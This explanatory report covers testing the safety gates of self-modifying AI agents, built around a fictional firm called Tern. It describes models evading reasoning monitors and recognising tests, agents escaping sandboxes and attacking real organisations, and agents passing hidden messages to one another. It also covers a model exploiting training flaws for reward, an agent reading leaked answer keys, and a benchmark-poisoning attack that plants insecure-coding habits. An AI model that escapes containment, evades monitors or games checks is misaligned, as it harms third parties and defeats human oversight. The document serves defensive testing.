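AISI's early hacking tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. AISI moved to cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks. One range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI did not plant a way in.

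AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in and reached their goal in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

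*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents. One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

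Other conditions may have made the network harder to attack than a real company's. It was small, and it had no old systems or real users who could make mistakes.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so they may not cancel out. The result shows that both models can break into a well-secured but unattended network of this size from a favourable starting point. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret if that model started from the same position, because the set-up error would then have helped all three models.

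The same problems arise in tests of a gate. If Tern leaves its human approvers out of the replica, an attack may succeed that they would have noticed. If the approvers take part but have only two changes a day to read, they may catch an attack they would miss in the week before Christmas, when they have fifty. A set-up error can also make every attack fail. If the replica's tracking tool isn't properly connected to the agent, the testers' false tracking data never reaches the agent, and the results look the same as they would with a strong defence.

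The software around the model also affects its behavior. OpenAI evaluated how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it during hacking tasks, and found that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. A test of the bare model could therefore greatly overstate the danger from the finished product. But an agent that rewrites its own prompts has this protection only as long as it keeps the relevant instructions. Tern should test both the agent as customers receive it and later versions that have edited those instructions.

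Long histories are especially hard to simulate. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most safety benchmarks for agents use fixed or resettable environments and fairly short tasks, so they reveal little about failures that build up through a series of individually harmless actions. Tern's agent might write notes for months before two of them combine into a harmful rule, and a three-week test that starts with an empty memory would probably miss this.

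### Agents that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the safety report that OpenAI published with these models in November 2026. OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being evaluated, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

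Suppose Tern's agent recognises the replica by its dummy bank accounts and becomes suspicious of tracking data that it would trust in normal work. It never proposes a harmful change, so the gate has nothing to reject and all 30 campaigns fail. The clean result would reflect the agent's caution during tests, and Tern would learn almost nothing about the gate.

How much this matters depends on the type of gate the attack has to get past. A gate that compares scores with fixed thresholds applies the same rule in a test as in daily use, although the scores come from an agent that may be behaving unusually well. If the gate uses a language model to judge each change, that model may also recognise the test. Testers can avoid part of the difficulty by submitting some harmful changes directly to the gate, as if the agent had written them. They should also record whether each attack failed because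 the agent proposed nothing or because the gate refused the change.

If the agent is the adversary, a clean result from a sandbox is weak evidence. An agent that wanted to keep a harmful change would have a reason to wait until the test was over. Self-modification makes this worse, since the agent could leave later versions a note on how to recognise the test environment. Tern's claim excludes this adversary, so Tern can't use a pass in January as evidence about an adversarial agent.

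A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, and at first they treated the real companies they found online as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026.

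Harmful behaviour in a sandbox may therefore overstate what a model would do if it knew that its victims were real. The three incidents give mixed evidence on this. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but carried on. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison of the models.

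Shadow running offers a partial check on whether the agent can tell it is being tested. If the agent proposes very different changes for live complaints than for the invented ones in the replica, it may be recognising the replica, or the invented complaints may be unrealistic. Either way, Tern would have a reason to distrust the replica's results.

### Agents that left their test environments

The Claude models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran it, had misunderstood each other about whether it was sealed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a few hundred trial runs would probably not have revealed the problem.

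The most serious incident involved a fictional target company that shared its name with a real website. Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another incident, 15 real systems ran a harmful program that Claude had published. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

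In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared service that let them install software packages, and used those flaws to reach the internet. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for help with their test tasks. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

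In a third case, the agents had internet access because the testers had provided it on purpose, not because of a mistake or an escape. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do on the internet.

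These cases call for different precautions. Checking the network settings would have revealed Anthropic's open connection, but not the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found. Clear instructions might have helped in AISI's test, where the agents were supposed to be online. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks its outside testers to do all of the following:

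- **Check the seal.** Testers verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access.
- **Attack the sandbox first.** The model tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and reports back if it succeeds.
- **State the limits as instructions.** A prompt should tell the model not to use the internet. A statement that it has no access may turn out to be false.
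- **Watch the run.** A monitor that knows the limits ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model exceeds them.

US agencies issued voluntary guidance in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes for model tests.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. OpenAI's experience supports this. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during it.

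This complicates tests of a gate, because an AI agent told to get a harmful change past a sound gate has an impossible task, and nobody can know beforehand whether the gate is sound. Tern should tell its attacking agents that they may report failure and stop. The limit of 20 attempts per campaign also helps, since it prevents an agent from searching indefinitely for a way around the rules.

The OpenAI incident also affects how testers count attempts. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the shared package service to leave messages for one another, and continued work that others had started. If something similar happened in Tern's replica, the 30 campaigns would not be independent.

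### The case for testing live

Even a perfectly sealed replica lacks the pressures under which staff defend the live system. The EU considers this important enough that its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing of their live systems, normally at least every three years. The testers research who would be likely to attack that particular firm and imitate those attackers against the systems that support its critical functions.

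TIBER-EU sets out how to run such a test. The attack lasts at least twelve weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so they can test the next layer of defence. Like the router error in Zero Energy, a leg-up gives the testers extra access, but the control team grants it deliberately and records it. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together.

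In live tests of two organisations that run critical infrastructure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gained extensive control of both networks, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. A simulation without security staff would not have shown this difference.

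For Tern, a live test could show whether approvers read changes carefully on a busy day and whether anybody responds to the gate's alerts. It could also reveal connections that the replica lacks, such as a nightly job that copies the agent's memory to another department. These are good reasons to test live, but only after a replica test, so that customers aren't exposed to flaws that Tern could have found with dummy accounts.

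A bank's systems also stay broadly the same during a twelve-week test, but the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce about 480 new versions in that time. Any of them may inherit changes the testers made to an earlier one.

This inheritance is a particular hazard of live tests on self-modifying systems. Suppose the testers plant a note in the live agent's memory allowing large refunds without approval after two failed deliveries. The agent uses the note to write a new refund tool, and a week later it condenses its memory and merges the note into a longer summary. The testers delete the original note at the end of the exercise, but the tool and the summary remain. Roesner and Kohno found that harmful changes to coding agents can survive further self-modification, so Tern can't count on later updates to remove them.

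### Precautions for a live test

Tern's January rules forbid any contact with the live payment network, so a live test would need new permissions and a new scope. It would also need a safe version of the harm. For example, the testers could try to make the agent pay €51 without approval to an account that Tern owns. This would break the rule that the gate should protect but keep the money within the company. A completely harmless change wouldn't test the gate, because the gate is supposed to accept harmless changes.

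Tern takes a snapshot before the testers get any access, because one taken after the first attack could already contain a planted change. The snapshot is a complete copy of the agent's prompts, tools, memory and code, together with the protected core.

Anthropic's training of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows both the value of a saved version and its limits. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that the model was exploiting flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier that hadn't learned this behaviour, and changed the training environments because the same tasks could have taught the model the behaviour again. Tern has a similar problem if the testers' messages are still in the complaints inbox after the rollback, because the restored agent will read them and may write the harmful note again.

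During the test, accepted changes should go into a separate line of versions that serves only the test accounts. No version in this line may become the parent of a version that other customers use. The line needs its own memory and its own copies of any service that the agent can write to, because a shared service can carry information between the two lines, as OpenAI's package service did between its agents. If the test line produces a useful change, Tern can resubmit that change to the gate from a clean version.

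Each test change also needs an expiry date, after which it stops working even if the testers forget about it or lose access. The protected core has to enforce the date, because the agent can rewrite or drop a sentence like "ignore this after 5 March" in its memory. The date should apply to the whole test line, not just the planted note, since a tool that the agent built from the note won't carry the note's date. On the expiry date, the core shuts down every version in the line.

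Finally, Tern needs proof of removal. The core compares the files of the live agent with the snapshot and accounts for every difference. In a fresh session, the testers then repeat the situation that triggered the harmful payment and check that the agent asks for approval. They also look outside the agent, for example at copies of its memory and scheduled jobs. Passwords and keys that the test line could read need replacing, even if nobody saw the agent use them.

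The OpenAI incident shows why deleting the visible traces isn't enough. By 8 July 2026, the company had rebuilt the package service after an outage, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, but the agents had already found a new way to exchange them. An internal team had observed the messaging in late May, but the people who led the July response didn't know how significant it was, so they hadn't set out to prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, in a separate test run, another model found material for a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login.

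## One exercise in full, on three coding agents that rewrite themselves

Programmers often write a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in the same language it translates. An older version then compiles each new one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) used this to show that a program can contain a backdoor, a secret way in, even when its source code is clean.

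The argument starts from two harmless observations. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and a compiler can retain information that no longer appears in its source. Thompson's example is the vertical tab character, whose numerical code is 11. A programmer writes the number into the compiler's source once and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the character's ordinary name, because the compiled compiler already contains the number. Every later version inherits the 11, although it is no longer in the source.

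Thompson then replaced the number with a backdoor. His altered compiler added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program, and it copied both alterations into any compiler it translated. He could then restore the compiler's clean source, and anyone who compiled it with the altered compiler got another altered compiler.

Thompson actually built his backdoored compiler. According to research!rsc's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), the code dates to 1975 and consists of 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Another group at Bell Labs copied the compiler and became suspicious because a bug made it grow each time it compiled itself. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) shows that build tools other than compilers can sustain the same kind of attack.

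*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proposes a defence for compilers. Testers compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, then use the result to compile the source again. If the final output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models vary from run to run, so two runs without tampering will usually produce different agents. Comparing the agents' files therefore can't show that one of them is clean, and testers have to compare how the agents behave.

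### The question and the design

In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno adapted Thompson's compiler attack to a self-modifying coding agent. They asked whether someone who controls only the benchmark can make later versions of an initially honest agent write insecure code on ordinary tasks.

In the main experiment, code is "insecure" if it skips a standard security check. The code otherwise works, so a user who only tries it out will not notice anything wrong.

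The targets were the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents, three coding agents that rewrite their own tools, instructions or code. Roesner and Kohno wrote two matching benchmarks of five tasks each, one tampered with and one clean as a control. If an agent also wrote insecure code after improving itself on the clean benchmark, the cause would be the model or self-modification in general rather than the tampering.

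Roesner and Kohno did two separate runs for most combinations of agent, model and benchmark. A run lasted 12 generations on the Darwin Gödel Machine, four on SICA and five on Hyperagents. They then took one evolved agent from each run and gave it ten held-out tasks, three times each, for a total of 30 solutions per run. None of these tasks called for or hinted at skipping the check.

They chose the agent with the highest benchmark score among those that still carried the relevant change. This rule could have favoured the attack, because a user would normally run the final agent, and evolution might have discarded the harmful change by then. But in every run that produced insecure code, the chosen agent was also the one a user would have run, so the rule did not affect the successes.

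The experiments used three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the strongest models in late 2025. Not every model could run every agent. SICA's self-improvement step was too hard for gpt-oss-120b, and on Hyperagents only Sonnet 4.5 produced usable changes. These gaps make it harder to tell whether an outcome came from the agent's design or its model.

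### Results on ordinary tasks

The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 in each run.

| Agent | Model | After the tampered benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | No run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
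| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | No run |

None of the 240 solutions from the eight clean runs was insecure. This is the strongest part of the study because it links the insecure code to the tampering. SICA with Sonnet 4.5 had no clean run. That combination probably wouldn't have written insecure code without tampering, since Sonnet 4.5 wrote safe code in clean runs on Hyperagents and SICA did so with Qwen3.5-397B, but those runs don't replace the missing one.

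In SICA and Hyperagents, the harmful change was a standing instruction that the agent wrote for itself. Some of these instructions were milder than the behaviour they led to. With Sonnet 4.5, SICA's instruction allowed for skipping the check "when needed", and the agent then skipped it in all 30 solutions, though skipping was never needed. A human reviewer might have thought this change reasonable and approved it. Automated review did not reliably stop the harmful changes either.

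The two models that failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine did so at different points. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that produced insecure code by default, but never used it on the held-out tasks. Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that kept the check unless someone asked to leave it out. Both models score zero in the table, but gpt-oss-120b left a harmful tool in an accepted version, and a later version might start to use it. An owner would want to know about the tool even though it had done no damage.

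In all ten held-out tasks, as in the benchmark tasks, the main job was the operation that the check protects. Roesner and Kohno therefore wrote five more tasks in which that operation was only a small part of the job. They gave each task to the seven contaminated agents three times in each of two wordings. The agents skipped the check in 101 of 105 solutions when the description mentioned the kind of operation involved, and in 92 of 105 when it gave less of a hint. The starting agents never skipped it. Reminding the agent about security did not reliably prevent the omission, since a contaminated Hyperagents agent still skipped the check in a task with "secure" in its name.

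### Why a benchmark has so much influence

Self-modifying agents tend to overfit to the tasks used to select their changes, even without an attacker. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers let agents revise their harness on 45 tasks, used ten others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The chosen harness showed no significant gain over the original on those 34 tasks, although the same method had raised scores on the tasks used for the revisions. The researchers suspect that the revisions contained shortcuts for particular tasks.

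Such a shortcut is usually useless on other tasks, and the agent's owner finds out when scores on new tasks fail to rise. The shortcut in Roesner and Kohno's experiment carried over to new tasks and harmed security there without lowering any score. An ordinary held-out test, which measures only whether the code works, would have missed it. To catch it, the owner needs held-out tasks that also measure security, and has to keep them away from whoever supplies the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno similarly suggest that whenever an agent improves itself on an outside benchmark, the owner should add an internal one that rewards the properties worth preserving.

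### The altered Darwin Gödel Machine

The successful attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine comes with a large qualification, because Roesner and Kohno changed the system before they attacked it.

The original system's improvement prompt steers the agent towards general coding skills and away from fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary experiments, the agent never produced the kind of tool that the attack depends on. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to encourage tools for specific kinds of problem. This breaks their own threat model, under which the attacker may control only the benchmark. They call the change "substantial" and mark the altered system with a separate symbol throughout the paper.

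The Darwin Gödel Machine result therefore shows only whether the attack would work if the system's designers had written a more permissive prompt. The attack worked with Qwen3.5-397B but not with the other two models. Under the stated threat model, the study demonstrates the attack on two systems, SICA and Hyperagents. Anyone who cites it as a successful attack on three self-modifying agents should mention the altered prompt in the same sentence.

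The altered version is still useful because it resembles a positive control, a version known to be weak that testers attack in the same way to show that they can find a real weakness. The tampered benchmark worked against the altered system, so its failure against the original was probably not due to a defect in the benchmark, and the rewritten prompt is the obvious explanation.

The evidence that the original system resists tampering is weaker than the evidence that the altered one doesn't. It comes from preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no table of runs, and the researchers stopped once they had found a version they could attack. A more persistent attacker might have found a benchmark that worked with the original prompt. The system's developers included those sentences in the prompt to keep agents from specialising too much in the benchmark, and the resistance to tampering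 seems to have been a side effect. Another developer could remove them to get higher scores without realising that they affected security.

### Contamination that outlasts the benchmark

Roesner and Kohno tested what happens when the owner of a contaminated agent stops using the tampered benchmark and lets the agent keep improving itself on a different one. They took one contaminated agent from each system and continued it for several more generations under four conditions: the tampered benchmark again as a control, the clean benchmark, a general benchmark for secure coding, and a benchmark they designed to undo this particular contamination. They then counted insecure solutions out of 30, as before.

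| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tampered benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark made with knowledge of the problem | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark didn't help because an agent could keep the harmful instruction and still get full marks. Merely leaving an instruction in place is a weaker kind of persistence than that of Thompson's compiler, which put its backdoor into every new version.

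The failure of the general security benchmark is more surprising, because Roesner and Kohno had added a task on the check that the agents were skipping. The wording of that task did not reliably trigger the harmful behaviour, so the agent passed about half the time without changing itself. It then continued to skip the check in the held-out tasks, which were worded differently. A security test can therefore cover the right subject without reproducing the circumstances in which an agent misbehaves.

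The benchmark made with knowledge of the problem worked much better, but only one of the two zeros in the table reflects a complete repair. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA rewrote the instruction so that the check stayed on by default, but left part of the old text in place. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained a second, safe tool but kept the harmful one, which it still used in eight solutions.

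*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* explains that recovery is harder to prove than an attack because one success proves an attack, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the harmful influence could become active again. By that standard, SICA's 30 safe solutions are encouraging, but they don't show what the remaining text might do in other kinds of task. The survey also recommends testing after the agent has resumed changing itself. Roesner and Kohno let their agents continue under new benchmarks, but they didn't follow the repaired agents any further.

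An owner who knows enough to write the special benchmark may not need it. The models stayed fixed in these experiments and all the harm was in the agent's files, so rolling back to a version from before the tampering should remove it, if the owner also discards the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno didn't test this. The rollback would have to go back a long way, because the harmful instruction appeared early: in generation one of one SICA run with Qwen3.5-397B and generation two of the other, and in generation three of one Hyperagents run and generation two of the other. It would also erase everything useful that the agent had learned since then.

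### A leaked answer key

During preliminary runs on Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno found that Sonnet 4.5 was reading the answers to the benchmark.

Hyperagents gives its coding agent a copy of a small programming project inside an isolated container. The hidden tests and the reference solution are supposed to stay outside until the agent has finished. They were not among the visible files, but the copy included the project's git history, a record of its versions. One version contained both the tests and the solution, and Sonnet 4.5 retrieved them.

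Roesner and Kohno repaired the fault by stripping the history from the agent's container. They found and repaired the same fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also reported it to the developers of Hyperagents, who confirmed both the fault and the repair. The fault may not have distorted the published Hyperagents scores, because that work used older models for this type of benchmark. Of the models in the new study, only Sonnet 4.5 exploited the leak.

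If the leak had been left open, it could have made the attack look more effective than it was. The reference solutions in the tampered benchmark were insecure, and Roesner and Kohno observed that reading them made Sonnet 4.5 easier to contaminate. An outsider would have benefited from a bug in the test set-up that another developer might already have fixed. The reported Hyperagents results come from the repaired version, so they don't depend on the leak.

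Treating the agent's behaviour as sabotage would be wrong. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security flaw in some software and searched the project's history for the original fix. A human developer would do the same, and whoever left the fix there is at fault. That benchmark's standard set-up replaces the history with a new one that contains only the flawed version.

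Leaks of this kind can noticeably raise scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), another coding benchmark, reports that its test environments for most programming languages still contained the reference fixes. It compares eight models on 300 tasks before and after the later history was removed. No model did better afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, but it is unlikely to explain why none of the eight models improved.

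A leak can do lasting damage in a self-modifying system. An agent that finds the answers scores higher, so the gate will tend to accept whatever change led it to look for them, and later versions may inherit the habit. Hidden tests belong to the protected core, but here the protection covered only the current files. Before the first run, testers should log in with the agent's permissions and search for the tests. They should search again when they switch to a stronger model, since three weaker or older models might use the same set-up for months without revealing the flaw.

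### How much one or two runs can prove

All 30 solutions in a run come from the same evolved agent, which consults the same instruction or tool each time. A result like 30 out of 30 therefore shows that this agent skips the check consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether a new run would produce another agent like it. For that question, the sample is only one or two runs for each combination in the main experiment.

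*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends that researchers repeat the process with different random starting points or task orders. It also recommends preserving the starting agent, the update history and the rejected changes, and using separate tasks for making changes, selecting them and testing the result. Roesner and Kohno meet some of these recommendations, since they used separate held-out tasks and published their code and logs. They didn't repeat the process often enough to estimate a rate, but others can use the published material to add the missing runs.

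The choice of weakness also limits what the results show. A full run on the Darwin Gödel Machine takes roughly 1,000 calls to a model, so Roesner and Kohno first screened five candidate weaknesses with smaller tests. They checked whether the starting agent wrote the insecure code on tampered tasks but not on clean ones, whether it then proposed a harmful tool, and whether it built the tool as proposed. The first check excluded some cases, including one weakness for which gpt-oss-120b already wrote insecure code in six of ten solutions to clean tasks. Nobody could have attributed later insecure code in that case to an attack.

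Two of the five candidate weaknesses passed the screening, and one of them was used in the main experiment. The other led to insecure solutions in one of nine tampered runs, 12 out of 30 in that run. It led to no harmful change in SICA or Hyperagents within four generations. With these two systems' original prompts, the attack therefore succeeded in all five tampered runs with the first weakness and in neither of the two runs with the second. Choosing the most promising weakness is a reasonable way to look for an attack that works, since a real attacker would do the same, but it means that the results in the main table describe a hand-picked case.

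Roesner and Kohno later used what they had learned to build attacks for two more weaknesses, with one run per system. For the first, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine wrote insecure code in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. For the second, the Darwin Gödel Machine did so in all 30 solutions, Hyperagents in 23 and SICA in 9, though the code from Hyperagents and SICA had a milder form of the weakness. None of the starting agents wrote insecure code on these tasks. The attack therefore works for more than one weakness, but complete success seems less typical than the main table suggests.

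The causes of success and failure are hard to separate because the agent and the model varied together. Sonnet 4.5, the only model that ran on all three systems, resisted on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but not on SICA or Hyperagents, so the system around the model evidently matters. But the three systems differ in their prompts, in the number of generations and in whether the agent writes tools or instructions, and any of these differences could be responsible. Roesner and Kohno acknowledge that they did not settle the question. Models are easier to compare on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, where the system stayed the same and only Qwen3.5-397B failed to resist, although that comparison too rests on two runs per model.

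The test conditions also favoured the attacker because every task in the tampered benchmark served the attack. An attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion would probably hide a few such tasks among many ordinary ones, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether such a diluted benchmark would still work. They did not test whether anyone would adopt the benchmark. All three targets are research systems, and as far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses them to write software for real customers.

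The study proves that someone who supplies a benchmark can get a self-modifying agent to write insecure code on unrelated tasks without touching the agent or its model. Further evolution on a clean benchmark may leave the fault in place. Five runs on unaltered prompts are enough to show that the attack is possible, and one run with a proper control would have been enough. An owner who lets an agent improve itself on outside benchmarks therefore has good reason to include the benchmark suppliers in the threat model.

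The study doesn't establish how often the attack would succeed on a given system. Seven of the 11 tampered runs in the main table (64%) ended in an agent that always wrote insecure code, but six of the 11 used the altered prompt, and the researchers had picked the weakness because it looked promising. An estimate would require many separate runs on that system, as its owner uses it, with a fixed set of weaknesses chosen without regard to how well they work. To find out what protects an agent, researchers would need to compare the original and altered Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same model and number of generations.

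## Scoring the attempts

Recording only whether an attack was blocked is not enough. An attack can score zero and still leave a harmful change, such as the unused tool that stayed in one of the agents Roesner and Kohno attacked. A single verdict can also leave out a good response by the owner, such as noticing a successful attack and undoing it within the hour.

The table lists six outcomes worth recording, with example entries for a fictional attempt in Tern's January test. The testers used false tracking data to get the agent to write itself a new refund tool.

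| Question | Attempt 7 of campaign 12 |
|---|---|
| Did the gate accept the change? | Yes, at 10:04. |
| Did the change take effect? | Yes. At 10:19, in a fresh session with normal tracking data, the agent paid €120 to a dummy account without approval. |
| How long did detection take? | 25 minutes from the first payment. A program that compares payments with approvals raised an alert at 10:44. |
| How far did the damage spread? | Three payments totalling €310, and a note in the agent's memory recommending the new tool. |
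| Was the log complete? | Yes. It matched the referee's own record of the change, its author and the gate's decision. |
| Did rollback restore the earlier behaviour? | Yes. By 11:10 the agent was running its previous version and asked for approval in the same situation. |

Tern fails the test, but its detection and recovery worked and limited the loss to €310. Tern now knows that it has to repair the gate and can leave the alert alone. In another attempt, the gate might block a change that the log doesn't record. Tern would then pass on prevention but not know that somebody was attacking it.

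### Measuring damage and recovery

An average detection time is misleading if it leaves out the attacks that nobody detected. Suppose alerts catch two harmful changes after ten minutes each and never catch eight others. The average for detected changes is ten minutes, but that figure is nearly useless because it leaves out most of the changes. Testers should list the other eight as undetected and report how long each one ran.

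Measuring how far a change's effects spread is harder, because an agent's results differ between runs even when nothing has changed. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) uses a "blast radius", roughly the share of tasks whose outcome differs after a change. The researchers first ran an unchanged agent twice on 50 airline customer-service tasks and got a blast radius of 0.08 from chance alone. Three changes that a gate had accepted scored 0.24, 0.28 and 0.24. Without the first measurement, a reader would attribute those scores entirely to the changes. A different outcome may be better or worse, so testers also have to look at what changed.

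The same researchers tested whether undoing a change brings the old behaviour back. An agent restored from a saved copy matched the original to within one task in 20, about as closely as the original matched itself. An undo that the system generated afresh did not restore the behaviour and scored about 0.16 lower than the saved copy. Testers should therefore carry out the rollback and measure the result, not just check that the owner has an undo procedure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that recovery may also require more than the old prompt, such as the old tool versions and a memory format that the old version of the agent can read.

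A rollback can itself cause harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes restored agents that repeat an action they had already taken or regain a permission that should have lapsed. If Tern restores a version saved just before a refund went out, the agent may pay the refund again. The survey found no work on such agents that reports how often recovery succeeds, how much stored information it loses and what resources it requires, although database engineers have long had standard measures for these.

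The record should also list which descendants of the change the testers checked, because *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* counts a rollback as complete only for the descendants that somebody has discovered. For attempt 7, the record should list the note recommending the refund tool.

A hash chain is a useful basic check on the log. Each record contains a code calculated from the one before it, so removing or reordering records breaks the chain. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a simulated self-modifying credit system with such a log, and all 43,814 of its records passed the check. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that the system never logged, so the referee keeps a separate record.

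Scoring changes one at a time misses harm that builds up over many changes. In one run by Tayebati and colleagues, the agent with the Self-Healing Harness began 0.017 ahead of the same agent without it and ended 0.016 behind, while the number of rules in force grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate individually. Tern should score each change and also the agent's final version in each campaign.

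### False rejections

Tern's pass rule excludes a gate that refuses everything, which would otherwise get a perfect security score. Outdated test data can produce such a gate, as one version of Akhtyamov's simulation shows. The agent decided which customers to flag for review and had to adapt after the regulator reinterpreted the rule it applied. In this version, the gate tested the agent's proposed changes on past cases still labelled under the old interpretation, so every correct adaptation looked like a mistake. The gate refused all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that made exactly the right change. No harmful change got through, but the agent kept applying the old interpretation.

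With the cases relabelled under the new rule, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of them increased errors on a second set of cases. Akhtyamov calls this a weak check because both sets came from the same pool. Even this gate wrongly refused some large repairs. It allowed a change to spoil at most 0.5% of the cases the agent had previously handled correctly. In the hardest setting, noise alone could push the correct repair over that limit, and only five of ten runs recovered. With the limit at 1%, all ten recovered, and the gate still accepted nothing harmful. The simulation included no language model, so these results are weak evidence about real agents. But without the count of false rejections, the useless gate would have looked as safe as the working one.

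Suppose Tern tries two gates on the same 100 harmful and 100 useful changes.

| | Gate A | Gate B | A gate that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes accepted | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Useful changes accepted | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| False rejections | 60 | 10 | 100 |

Gate A looks three times as secure as Gate B, but Gate B accepts 50 more useful changes and four more harmful ones. If useful and harmful changes arrive equally often, Gate A is the better choice only if one harmful change hurts Tern more than 12.5 useful changes help it.

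Harmful proposals are probably much rarer in daily use than in the test. If there are ten in every 10,000, Gate B lets in 0.4 more harmful changes on average and 4,995 more useful ones, and the break-even point rises to about 12,500 useful changes for each harmful one. This calculation no longer holds if an attacker can submit proposals at will, because the attacker then controls the share of harmful ones. Tern can get the two error rates from the test, but it has to estimate the share of harmful proposals and how serious each kind of error is.

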